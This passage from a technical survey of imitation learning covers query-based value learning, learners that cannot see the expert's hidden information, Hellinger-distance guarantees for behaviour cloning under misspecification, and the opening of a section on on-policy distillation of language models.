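up to further logarithmic factors, where Q_max is the highest possible total cost. The size of a policy class doesn't appear, but the other factors are large. For 10 steps, Q_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about a billion queries before the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and reduces this to about 100,000, although the learner still has to run a number of episodes of the original order. If 𝒬 is convex, the basic algorithm's bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴.

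OVI is consistent with Li's lower bound. In the maze, the expert's value function contains the answer to every quiz question, so 𝒬 would need a candidate for each of the 2^(2^H) possible sets of answers. The logarithm of its size is then of order 2^H, so OVI's bound is also exponential in H. OVI also still assumes that 𝒬 contains the expert's value function exactly. Viano and colleagues leave open what happens when it contains only an approximation.

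### Why recordings are not enough

Under the same assumption, no method can learn efficiently from recordings alone. In a small example, an episode starts in one of 1,000 equally common states, where one action leads to room A and the other to room B. The expert always goes to A, but it would succeed equally well in B, so both actions have the same value. In B, one of two buttons is correct, and 𝒬 contains one candidate for each possibility.

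The learner can copy the expert's first action in a start state it has seen, but in any other it has to guess, because the values don't indicate which action leads to A. After 500 recorded episodes, about 61% of the start states are still missing, so the learner enters B in about 30% of episodes. The recordings never show B, so it presses the wrong button in half of those episodes and fails about 15% of the time overall. It would never fail if it could ask the expert once in B.

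Viano and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed can grow in proportion to the number of states, even with two steps and two candidate value functions. Methods that derive their policy only from values can fail even with unlimited recordings. Such a method treats actions of equal value alike, so it would go to B half the time from every start state and press the wrong button in half of those episodes. The proof guarantees that it loses at least 1/4 in one of two possible environments. Recordings are enough if the expert often visits the states that the learner might reach, but Viano and colleagues consider this hard to ensure in practice.

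Knowing the cost function is not enough either, even with queries, because a learner may know which states have high cost without knowing which actions lead to them. The table summarises these results. "Yes" means that the number of samples grows only polynomially with the horizon, the required accuracy and the logarithm of the class size.

| What the learner's class is known to contain | Recordings only | Queries on the learner's own states |
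|---|---|---|
| The cost function | No | No |
| The expert's value function | No | Yes, with OVI |
| The expert's policy | Yes, with cloning | Yes, with DAgger |

### OVI with small networks

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on the same progressively smaller networks that made cloning and DAgger deteriorate, with hidden layers ranging from 64 units, the expert's width, down to 2. The tasks were CartPole, Acrobot, LunarLander and Pendulum, all from Gymnasium. Cloning and SPOIL, an earlier value-based method that learns from recordings, each received 10 expert episodes. DAgger and OVI each had 10 rounds of expert labels on the learner's episodes. Each result is an average over 50 random seeds.

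At full width, all four methods worked well. As the networks shrank, OVI had the highest average score at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL generally deteriorated faster, especially in CartPole and Acrobot. Its theory requires 𝒬 to contain the value function of every policy produced during training, and a small network is less likely to represent all of these than the expert's value function alone.

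The most helpful feature varied by task. In CartPole and Acrobot, the two value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger. In LunarLander and Pendulum, the two interactive methods did best, so querying the expert mattered more than learning values. OVI did best on average partly because it both queries the expert and learns values.

The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. It trained a single policy for all steps, collected states with the latest version of that policy, and replaced the exact updates with approximate neural network training. Its data included the expert's episodes as well as the learner's, because that improved the results. The experiment therefore supports combining values with queries, but it does not show that small networks could represent the expert's values.

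A separate test used an artificial environment in which 𝒬 did contain the expert's value function. OVI's cost approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. DAgger's episodes became more like the expert's, but OVI came to perform the task as well as the expert while the distance between its episodes and the expert's stayed the same.

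## When the expert sees what the learner cannot

A larger network does not help if the expert acts on information the learner never receives. Engineers often create this situation on purpose. They train an expert with full access to a simulator's state, then train a camera-only robot to imitate it. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is attractive because the robot can learn to see without having to learn to act at the same time.

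### The best match is an average

Let s be the full state and o what the learner observes, which may include its whole history. Several states can lie behind one observation. Let P(s | o) be the share of visits to o in which the true state is s. The learner's expected logarithmic loss at o is

−Σ_s P(s | o) Σ_a π*(a | s) ln π(a | o).

The learner's policy π(a | o) does not depend on s, so we can sum over s first. That replaces the expert with its average over the hidden states,

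π̄(a | o) = Σ_s P(s | o) π*(a | s),

and the loss is lowest when the learner plays exactly these probabilities. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove this and call the difference between the learned policy and the expert's the imitation gap. Squared loss averages the actions themselves, with the dangers described earlier.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) shows that the remaining loss equals the mutual information between the hidden information and the expert's action, which measures how much seeing the hidden information would improve predictions of the action. If the hidden information determines whether the expert goes left or right, but the two look equally likely to the learner, the remaining loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

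The weights P(s | o) depend on which policy was driving. If each state always produces the same observation, P(s | o) is the frequency of s under the driver's state distribution, divided by the total frequency of all states that produce o. The drifting car is an extreme case, because its learner cannot observe the position at all. The average expert action is then the share of time the car spends at the edge, so the target is p = 0.091 when the expert drives, but p = 0.52 when the policy with p = 0.091 drives. A policy matches its own target only at p = 0.270, the stable policy found earlier.

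On-policy training therefore does more here than in a fully observed problem, where it changes how much each state counts but not the expert's answer in a given state. With hidden information, it also changes the expert's answer to a given observation. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes on-policy imitation as a search for a fixed point, meaning a stable policy.

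### Two doors

Suppose one of two identical doors is safe, and each is equally likely to be the safe one. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 1, and opening the other gives 0. The expert knows which door is safe. The learner does not, but it can look first, which reduces its reward by 0.1.

| Policy | Opens left | Opens right | Looks first | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, left door safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
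| Expert, right door safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best imitator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Best policy for the learner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The expert never looks in its demonstrations, since looking would reduce its reward by 0.1 and reveal only what it already knows. Querying the expert doesn't help either, because in front of the doors it always names a door. Averaging its answers therefore gives looking a probability of zero, whatever the odds for each door.

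Weighting errors by the expert advantage favours looking, which has an average extra cost of 0.1, over opening a door, which has an average extra cost of 0.5. But it does so for the wrong reason, because the advantage is calculated as if the expert takes over after the learner's next action. The weighting would therefore favour any delaying action with a lower cost. If waiting had a cost of 0.05 and revealed nothing, the learner would keep waiting in front of the same two doors.

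Hidden information isn't always this harmful. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm that uses a diagram of which variables influence which to determine whether a learner can imitate the expert properly even though the two observe different variables.

### Imitating only where it is possible

If the learner can also observe rewards, it can imitate in some states and learn by trial and error in others. Weihs and colleagues do this with ADVISOR, which trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation, from the learner's own observations, and measures the divergence d between that policy's action probabilities and the expert's. In each state, the imitation loss has weight e^(−αd) and a reinforcement learning loss has weight 1 − e^(−αd). In front of the two doors, d is ln 2, so with α = 4 the imitation loss has weight 1/16. Once the learner has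 looked, the auxiliary policy can match the expert, so d falls to zero and the imitation loss has full weight.

ADVISOR was tested on Poisoned Doors, a harsher version of the problem. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a fixed code that the agent has to discover. The other doors need no code. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. The expert never opens the coded door, so an imitator picks among the others at random, which gives an average reward of −0.67 when there are four doors. In the experiment, imitation scored −0.59, reinforcement learning 0, and the usual combinations of the two −0.17. ADVISOR scored 1, the best possible without the expert's knowledge. Imitating first and switching to rewards later does badly because the learner has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance.

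The advantage also appeared in a more realistic task, navigating to given coordinates in simulated homes, where ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. In a search for household objects, however, reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6% to 29.9%. ADVISOR does not change the expert, but it needs a reward signal, from which the learner must learn any behavior the expert never demonstrates.

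Hossain and colleagues use a related idea for language models without adding a reward loss. Their expert is the same model as the learner, except that it also sees a written solution to the mathematics problem. They cut off the learner's attempts partway and had both the expert and the learner finish them. On attempts that had failed, the 1.7-billion-parameter expert reached the right answer 77% of the time and the learner 37%. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The expert's extra knowledge therefore matters mostly on failed attempts, where the learner cannot reproduce its behaviour.

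Training on all attempts raised the model's average score on three competitions by 3.05 points at 1.7 billion parameters but by only 0.14 at 8 billion. Training mostly on attempts with a verified answer raised it by 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the imitation gap, because most of the discarded attempts had reached the length limit before giving any answer, and the new method generates more attempts per problem.

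### Training the expert to be imitable

Warrington and colleagues change the expert instead. Their method, A2D (adaptive asymmetric DAgger), repeats three operations:

1. Run the learner, with occasional help from the expert, and record the states, observations and rewards.
2. Adjust the expert to increase the reward that a learner imitating it would receive.
3. Train the learner to imitate the adjusted expert.

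In the two-door problem, the expert would learn to look even though it knows the answer, because its imitator can use only that demonstration.

Two small grid worlds show how much this can matter. Each action gives a reward of −2, reaching the goal gives +20, and hitting a hazard gives −100. In Frozen Lake, the learner cannot see where the ice is weak, so it should walk around the lake. In Tiger Door, it can take extra actions to reach and press a button that reveals the hazard.

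| Task | Best score with full information | Imitator of the fixed expert | Best score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10.66 | −26.6 | 4 |
| Tiger Door | 6 | −54 | 2 |

The imitator walked straight across the ice in the first task and skipped the button in the second. A2D reached the best score available to the learner in both tasks. In a driving simulator, a child ran out from behind a parked truck in half the trials. The original expert slowed down only when there was a child, so its imitator approached at speed and often braked too late. A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation but avoided the collisions.

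A2D's convergence proof assumes exact updates and policy classes rich enough to contain the relevant averages. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that the method also needs an expert it can adjust by gradient steps, which rules out a human or an existing planner. Language models meet this condition easily. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains one model in both roles, rewarding the version with extra information for success while keeping it close to the version without it.

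### Working out the hidden state from history

Sometimes the learner can discover what is hidden while acting. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study an expert who knows which of five levers is correct. After each pull, the learner sees feedback that is sometimes wrong. Learners trained by cloning and learners trained on-policy can both use the full history, but they infer different things from it.

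Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random and the feedback is negative. That has probability 0.3 if lever 1 is correct and 0.7 if another is, so the chance that lever 1 is correct falls from 20% to

0.3/(0.3 + 4 × 0.7) = 10%.

On-policy training teaches the learner to act on these odds. A cloned policy has seen only histories that the expert produced, in which pulling lever 1 is itself strong evidence that lever 1 is correct. It behaves as if the chance were

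(0.9 × 0.3)/(0.9 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.025 × 0.7) = 79%.

It therefore probably pulls lever 1 again, and a second negative result raises the figure to 98%. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. If the feedback were wrong only 1% of the time, the first negative result would outweigh the pull, and the figure would be 8%.

The experiments show the same sensitivity. Under some settings, the cloned policy was still repeating its first lever after 2,000 pulls, so it succeeded in only a fifth of episodes. Small changes to the noise determined whether it failed this way or matched the expert. The on-policy learner matched the expert at every setting except feedback that was wrong exactly half the time, which carries no information. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, giving the learner the last five steps of history made cloning worse but caused no similar drop for DAgger.

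Swamy and colleagues prove that the amount by which an on-policy learner falls short of the expert per step is eventually at most μ times the learner's long-run error on its own histories, so early mistakes stop mattering. The bound for cloning sums the errors over the whole episode, and it is tight for some problems. To match the expert in the long run, the learner needs a history that eventually reveals the hidden information and an expert who could recover from the early mistakes. The levers satisfy both conditions, the second because a wrong pull does no lasting harm. If opening the wrong door ends the episode, the history reveals the hidden information too late for the learner to use it.

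### Distillation or reinforcement learning

A learner could also be trained without the expert, through reinforcement learning. The hidden state can still help as an input to the critic, a network that estimates future reward during training and is then discarded. The critic evaluates the learner's own policy, so looking before acting is credited with the reward the learner gains by using what it sees. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) found that imitating an expert was faster at first but levelled off at a lower performance than this method.

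Later comparisons are more favourable to imitation. In *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared DAgger, using an expert that saw the full state, with visual reinforcement learning, using a critic that also saw the full state. Across 16 simulated control tasks, DAgger was clearly better on the hard ones, defined as those where the expert needed more than 4 million steps to train. On easy tasks it performed about the same or slightly worse. DAgger usually took less computing time, even including the expert's training, but it did not clearly need fewer simulator steps.

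Song and colleagues find that the choice between the two depends on how predictably the state changes. In their model, each observation is misleading with probability at most δ. If the dynamics are deterministic, successive observations soon pin down the state, and the total distance between the expert's episodes and a good imitator's stays of order δ. If the state is redrawn at random at every step, old observations don't help and the errors add up to order δH. For δ = 0.01 and H = 100, the distance is about 0.01 in the first case and about 1 in the second, ignoring constants. A reinforcement learner is equally uncertain about the state, but it can choose the action with the best expected outcome instead of averaging the actions of an expert who could see the state.

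In tests on simulated walking robots, the learners saw only a few recent images. Without noise, DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning overtook DAgger as random noise was added to the humanoid's movements. More images per decision sometimes helped reinforcement learning but did not help DAgger.

With noise of 0.2, experts trained under stronger noise produced better learners than the expert trained at that level. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for a four-legged robot. Song and colleagues attribute this to smoothness. If the expert acts similarly in similar states, it matters less that the learner cannot tell them apart. Training under stronger noise is a simple way to make an expert easier to imitate, though the benefit disappeared when the robots moved without noise.

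None of these walking tasks requires the learner to search for information. For tasks that do, *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) gives the critic both the hidden state and the agent's observations. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) show in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* that a learner can also come to search by imitating an expert that never does. Suppose an object is in one of three rooms, and the learner has looked in the first without finding it. The expert, which knows where the object is, would go to the second room in some training episodes and the third in others, but never to the first. A learner that imitates the expert's average behavior therefore tries one of the two remaining rooms and, if the object isn't there, goes to the other.

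Averaging the expert's actions separately at every step can make such a search much slower. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end and a learner in the middle that sees one cell ahead. The averaged expert goes left or right with equal probability at every step until an end comes into view. If the ends are ten cells away, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with nine for walking in one direction. Poddar and colleagues' method, ASTEROID, avoids the problem by letting the learner build up a history, then training it on a whole stretch of expert behaviour that follows. The learner picks up the expert's persistence within each attempt and still uses its own failures to guide later attempts. In their tests, DAgger, which labels single steps, did worse than cloning.

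On robot tasks with limited sensing, ASTEROID needed about 100 times fewer simulator steps than reinforcement learning, which was competitive only in simpler environments. In one task, a robot had to use a camera on its wrist to find a peg and then insert the peg into a hole, and ASTEROID succeeded about 78% of the time. But ASTEROID can gather information only through actions the expert might take. If the learner in the two-door problem could return after a wrong choice, it would learn to try the other door, but it would never learn to look first.

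## What recorded demonstrations can and cannot teach

The classical H² bound for behaviour cloning is the usual argument for querying the expert in states the learner has reached, even though this takes more of the expert's time. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that the argument is weak when the policy class contains the expert, because cloning with the logarithmic loss then matches the worst-case guarantees of interactive learning. When the class does not contain the expert, the benefit of querying depends on whether one measures the learner's distance from the expert or its performance at the task.

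### Comparing whole episodes

The probability P_π(o) that policy π produces an episode o, meaning the full list of states and actions, is the product of the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The environment's factors are the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest total logarithmic loss also makes the recorded episodes most likely. Cloning with this loss therefore estimates the distribution of whole episodes by maximum likelihood, even though the learner never models the environment.

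Foster and colleagues measure the error by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(π, π*) = Σ_o (√P_π(o) − √P_π*(o))².

It is 0 if the two policies produce the same distribution over episodes, and 2 if they never produce the same episode. For a finite class that contains the expert, n recorded episodes bring D² down to at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ. If the expert is deterministic and an episode costs at most R, the learner's extra cost satisfies

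J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 4R · D²(π, π*).

With a billion policies, 1,000 recorded episodes and δ = 0.05, the two bounds together put the extra loss below about 20% of R. This limit doesn't depend on the horizon, so it is the same for episodes of 10 steps and 10,000 steps.

Foster and colleagues outline the proof in the published version. It uses the chance of at least one mismatch in an episode instead of the number of mismatches. Until the first mismatch, learner and expert take the same actions and see the same states, so this chance is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. For example, over 100 steps the cloned car with a drift rate of 0.001 disagrees with the expert far more often on its own states than on the expert's, but the chance of any disagreement is 9.4% in both cases. An episode without a mismatch adds no cost, and one with a mismatch adds at most R. The extra cost is therefore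 at most R times this chance, and this chance is at most 4D².

All of this is consistent with the H² example. In the three-state problem, each episode has a 0.1 chance of a mismatch, and a wrong turn still spoils all 100 steps. The new analysis changes how quickly demonstrations are guaranteed to reduce the error. The classical analysis bounds the mismatch rate per step at order ln|Π|/n and multiplies it by RH, while the new one bounds the rate for the whole episode at the same order and multiplies it only by R.

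### When queries still help a learner that could copy its expert

Foster and colleagues also prove that for some problems no learner can do better than order H/n, even with queries and with a recoverability constant μ of 1. A rare situation can produce such a limit. Suppose each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking place entirely on snow, where one of two actions is right at every step and the other loses one unit of reward. After 1,000 episodes there is a 37% chance that the learner has never seen snow. In that case it has to guess what to do on snow, whether the expert drove in those episodes or answered questions about them.

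Queries to the expert can help if the learner has a separate policy for each step, as in forward training. With a billion possible policies for each of 100 steps, ln|Π| is about 2,072, compared with 21 for one policy shared across steps. If penalties in an episode can total up to 100 and μ is 1, the guarantee for cloning is then about 100 times weaker than the one for a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss. The two guarantees are of the same order when the policy is shared, and most neural network policies do share their weights across steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* found quadratic growth because its learners could choose freely at every step.

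One experiment lengthened the episodes from 50 steps to 500 for a simulated walking robot, and another lengthened them from 50 to 300 for the Atari game BeamRider. The cloned policy's shortfall as a share of the total reward did not increase in either experiment.

An expert that randomizes its actions is harder to copy than a deterministic one. The extra cost is of order √(σ² ln|Π|/n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its total cost. In the worst case σ is of order H, so the number of episodes has to grow with H². Querying the expert does not remove this growth. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves a similar lower bound on the number of demonstrations for learners that may also practise in the environment.

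Foster and colleagues list three benefits of interaction that their worst-case comparison does not rule out: the learner may be able to use a simpler representation, the expert may report values instead of actions, and the learner may explore more useful states. Viano and colleagues' lower bound for learning from recordings depends on the first benefit, because it assumes a small class of value functions but does not assume a small class of policies. Foster and colleagues also leave a thorough study of misspecification to later work.

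### How the logarithmic loss picks the wrong model

The inequality J(π) − J(π*) ≤ 4R · D² holds for any learner, whether or not its class contains the expert. Realizability matters in the earlier step, from recordings to a small D². If no policy in the class has a small D², a learner can at best hope to come close to the one with the smallest. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore ask for a guarantee of the form

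D²(learned policy, π*) ≤ C_apx · (smallest D² in the class) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

The approximation factor C_apx is at least 1. If it stays constant as the episode length H grows, longer episodes do not amplify the error. For the logarithmic loss, C_apx can grow in proportion to H.

An example adapted from one of their proofs shows why. An expert answers every prompt with a fixed text of 100 tokens, and the class contains only two models. Model A copies the expert except on 0.1% of prompts, where it gives each correct token a probability of 1/10. Model B copies the expert except on a different 20% of prompts, where it gets the first token wrong with probability 1/5.

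| Model | Share of answers that differ from the expert's | Average log loss, 100 tokens | Average log loss, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.230 | 0.023 |
| B | 4% | 0.045 | 0.045 |

With 100 tokens, minimizing the logarithmic loss selects model B, which is wrong 40 times as often as model A. Model A rarely fails, but each failure adds ln 10 to the loss at every token, so the penalty grows with the length of the text, even though the answer is only wrong once. For texts of up to 19 tokens, minimizing the loss would have selected model A. The squared Hellinger distances are about 0.002 for A and 0.042 for B, so C_apx is at least 21 here, and unlimited demonstrations would not reduce it.

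If model A gave one correct token a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite and C_apx would be unbounded. Otherwise, C_apx is at most of order H · ln W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and the learner's probability for the same action. That bound has a further factor of 1/δ, which Rohatgi and colleagues remove by training on several separate parts of the data and comparing the results on the remaining data. If the recordings include the expert's probabilities, mixing a little of them into the learner's probabilities removes the dependence on W, but the factor H remains in both cases.

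### An estimator that caps the damage

The recordings contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics called the ρ-estimator, which compares policies in pairs. For each recorded episode, let x be the probability of the expert's actions under one policy divided by their probability under its rival. The score is

τ(x) = (1 − √x)/(1 + √x),

which is positive when the rival explains the episode better and always lies between −1 and 1. The estimator selects the policy whose worst average score against any rival is lowest.

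In the example, model A's score against model B is almost exactly 1 on the prompts where A fails, and these prompts contribute 0.001 to the average. On the 20% where B is unreliable, x is 1/0.8 and the score is −0.056, which contributes −0.011. The average is −0.010, which favors A. A failure on one prompt now scores at most 1, however long the text is, whereas its logarithmic loss was 230.

For every finite class, the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C_apx without querying the expert or running the learner, and it needs about as many demonstrations as cloning does in the realizable case. But it multiplies probabilities over whole episodes and must search jointly for the best policy and its strongest rival. That search is easy over a handful of policies but impractical over the parameters of a large network.

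Rohatgi and colleagues study how much computation it takes to train models whose next-token probabilities are proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of fixed features. The logarithmic loss is convex in the weights, so training is efficient.

| Method | Order of C_apx | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic loss | H · ln W | Efficient |
| Blocks of K tokens, two possible tokens | H/K | Polynomial for fixed K, but rises steeply with K |
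| ρ-estimator | Constant | No efficient method known |

The method in the middle row learns each block of K tokens as a unit, using a relaxed version of the ρ-estimator. For 1,000 tokens and K = 10, it reduces the factor from order 1,000 to order 100. If it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, a standard assumption in cryptography, then no fast method can bring the factor close to a constant. This result does not rule out a fast method with a factor such as √H, and it does not cover learners that can see the expert's probabilities, as in distillation.

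Another theorem applies to any method that fixes the policy for each step in turn, using only the expert's behaviour up to that step and the policies already chosen. For some problems, the factor for such a method is at least of order H even with unlimited data. These methods include forward training, which queries the expert on the learner's states, so interaction alone does not remove this factor. But the smallest D² in the construction is 2^(−H), so the theorem implies little about classes that are noticeably misspecified. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor H.

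### One useful demonstration in a hundred

A constant C_apx is useful only if some policy in the class is close to the expert. Over 100 steps, even the best policy in the drifting car's class has almost no chance of reproducing a whole expert episode, so every policy's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is above 1.999, where the maximum is 2. These distances are all within a factor of 1.001 of the smallest, yet the policies differ greatly in how long they leave the car at the edge.

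Zhang and colleagues therefore measure success at the task, and find that what recordings can teach is limited even when the task has only one step. Suppose there are 20 equally common types of problem and three methods for solving them. The direct method always works, but the learner cannot carry it out. The learner can carry out the other two, but only one of them works on each type of problem, and which one works varies by type. The expert uses the direct method 99% of the time and the other working method 1% of the time, so it never fails. The learner's class has 2²⁰ policies, one for each way of assigning the two remaining methods to the 20 types, and one of these policies also never fails.

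Only one demonstration in 100 contains anything the learner can use. The probability that a given type remains unresolved after N demonstrations is therefore (1 − 1/2,000)^N. For an unresolved type, the learner guesses wrong half the time.

| Demonstrations | Failure rate, 1 in 100 useful | Failure rate, all useful |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 30% | Almost 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | Almost 0 |

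The general result uses a coverage coefficient C, the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy in the class gives an action and the probability that the expert gives it. Here C is 1/0.01 = 100. For every value of C, Zhang and colleagues construct problems in which any method that learns from recordings has a failure rate of at least order

C · ln|Π|/N,

until this reaches 1. In a realizable problem with an optimal expert, C is 1 because the expert is itself the best policy in the class. Under misspecification C can be arbitrarily large.

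The ρ-estimator does not help. The working method's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is 1.8 and the failing method's is 2, so even a learner that always fails is within a factor of 1.12 of the best squared distance.

### What the learner has to ask

In this example, the learner can overcome the limit by trying one of its two methods and asking how likely the expert would be to use it. The answer is 1% if the method works and 0 if it doesn't, so one question shows which method works for that type of problem. Asking 100 questions on randomly chosen problems reduces the failure rate to about 0.3%, which would take 10,000 demonstrations to achieve.

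What the learner asks the expert matters as much as being able to ask. In a one-step problem, every policy faces the same states, so an expert that only names an action, as in DAgger, would name the direct method 99% of the time and teach the learner no faster than recordings do. One recording of each type would also be enough if it listed the expert's probability for all three methods. A language model's answers can't be recorded this way because there are far too many possible texts to list.

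Zhang and colleagues give a condition under which such questions lead to a good policy. They write the learner's training score, a chosen function of the expert's probability for an answer, as

α · reward + remainder,

where a term that depends only on the prompt may be added. Suppose the remainder favours no policy with a near-optimal score over the best one by more than δ. A policy whose training score is within ε of the optimum then has a reward within (ε + δ)/α of the best policy's. In the example, capping the expert's probability at 0.01 gives both working methods a score of 0.01 and the failing one a score of 0. So α is 0.01 and the remainder is zero.

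Matching the expert as closely as possible can fail when the policy class ties an irrelevant part of the action to a part that matters. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers (x, y), drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, and succeeds if y is at least 0. The expert's distribution is centred at (−2, 2). If the learner must keep its centre at x = 0 but y is free, the 
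closest centre is (0, 2), which succeeds 97.7% of the time. If the centre must instead have x equal to y, the closest is (0, 0), which succeeds half the time. The centre (2, 2) would also succeed 97.7% of the time, but it is further from the expert's. On-policy distillation minimises a distance of this kind, so it would converge to (0, 0) even though it trains on the learner's own actions.

### Reconciling the results

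The findings disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things and make different assumptions.

| Result | What is measured | What is assumed | Do queries help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues, one policy for all steps | Task cost | Class contains the expert | Not in the worst case |
| Foster and colleagues, a policy for each step | Task cost | Class contains the expert, mistakes are recoverable | Yes, by a factor of up to R/μ |
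| Rohatgi and colleagues, any computation | Distance to the expert's episodes | Finite class | By a constant factor at most |
| Rohatgi and colleagues, one step at a time | Distance to the expert's episodes | Unlimited data | Not with forward training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Task success | Class contains a perfect policy but not the expert, who reports probabilities | Yes, by a factor of up to about C |
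| Viano and colleagues | Task cost | Value class contains the expert's values | Yes |

Sometimes recorded demonstrations lack only information about the environment. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a misspecified learner has to interact with the environment to find out which of its mistakes do the most harm. Their algorithm STILE, which looks for the policy whose states and actions best match the demonstrations, avoids this only because it is given the dynamics. For the drifting car, the closest match is p = 0.246, which is exactly the on-policy optimum. The recordings show what the expert does at the centre and at the edge, so a learner that is also given the car's dynamics needs no queries to find this policy. STILE's guarantee is much weaker than this example suggests. It allows an extra cost of about 3H times the remaining distance from the demonstrations. That distance is 0.79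 for the car, so the bound exceeds the maximum cost of an episode.

### Stopping when the recordings run out

A learner that cannot query the expert during training could still recognise when its recordings are no longer enough to determine what to do. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that can stop partway through an episode. It has recordings of the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only of the expert's states in a test environment with different dynamics. Dashcam footage from a new city, for example, shows where drivers went but not how they steered.

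Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy to act and a few others to serve as validators, all of which fit the demonstrations. The learner stops at the first state where a validator would act differently. If the class contains the expert, the expert's policy is among those that fit, but the learner can't identify it. It therefore uses the test recordings to find a small set of validators that rarely stops later than any other fitting policy would. For deterministic policies and n recordings from each environment, the stopping rate in training and the extra cost before stopping in the test environment (as a share of R) are both at most of order √(ln|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors.

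Under misspecification, the expert may not be among the candidates, and even the best candidates disagree with the demonstrations now and then. Goel and colleagues write Δ for the chance that the best policy in the class differs from the expert at least once in an episode, in whichever environment this is more likely. They allow validators to disagree with the demonstrations, at a penalty. With K validators and a penalty weight of K, and with unlimited recordings, the bounds are

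- stopping rate in training: 4(K + 1)Δ + 2/K
- extra cost before stopping, as a share of R: (1 + 4K)Δ + 2/K.

More validators catch more of the learner's mistakes, but each also adds disagreements of its own. Setting K to about 1/√Δ balances these effects and makes both bounds of order √Δ. If the best policy makes a mistake in one episode in 10,000, 100 validators keep both bounds near 6%. If it does so in one episode in 100, ten validators give bounds above 60%. Because Δ is measured per episode, a long horizon can make it large even when mistakes are rare at each step. For the drifting car over 100 steps, Δ is almost 1, so the bounds are too large to be useful.

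Experiments tested an approximate version in five simulated tasks, with 30 labelled demonstrations in each. The expert took over whenever the learner stopped. With a pendulum made 40% heavier in the test environment, the method closed 99.8% of the gap between the cloned policy and the expert, and the learner stopped in 2.4% of training episodes. For a two-legged walker whose motors had lost 60% of their torque, the method closed 51% of the gap, and the learner stopped in 1.6% of training episodes. A randomly chosen set of validators did much worse for the pendulum but about as well in the other four tasks. The experiments varied the environment but not the policy class, so they do not test the √Δ bound.

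SeqRejectron also needs the expert's states from the test environment before deployment, and its guarantee does not limit how often the learner stops there. If the learner hands over control, someone has to be ready to take it. Disagreement between validators also does not help when a problem leads the learner back to familiar-looking states. After a single shove at the start of an episode, the walker's later states resembled those in training, and the method closed none of the gap.

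## Training a smaller language model on its own outputs

Engineers often distil a large language model into a small one that costs less to run. The problem is usually misspecified, since the small model cannot reproduce everything the large one does. The large model, which serves as the expert, is easy to query because it can assign a probability to every word of any text, including text the small model wrote. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers and learns from the large model's probabilities for them.

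### Language models in the terms of imitation learning

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Adding that token gives the next state, so the environment is deterministic. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token. The expert is the large model, usually called the teacher, and the learner is the small model, or student. The student's possible weights define the policy class. Behaviour cloning here is supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote.

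*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) treats the teacher as an interactive expert, as in DAgger. The teacher supplies far more information than a human driver could, because a single pass over a finished text gives its probability for every possible next token at every position. The student reads the same text, so the teacher has no hidden information unless engineers add some to its prompt.

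### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Because the teacher supplies probabilities, training can compare two whole distributions in each state. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two versions:

forward KL = Σ_a π*(a | s) ln[π*(a | s)/π(a | s)]

reverse KL = Σ_a π(a | s) ln[π(a | s)/π*(a | s)].

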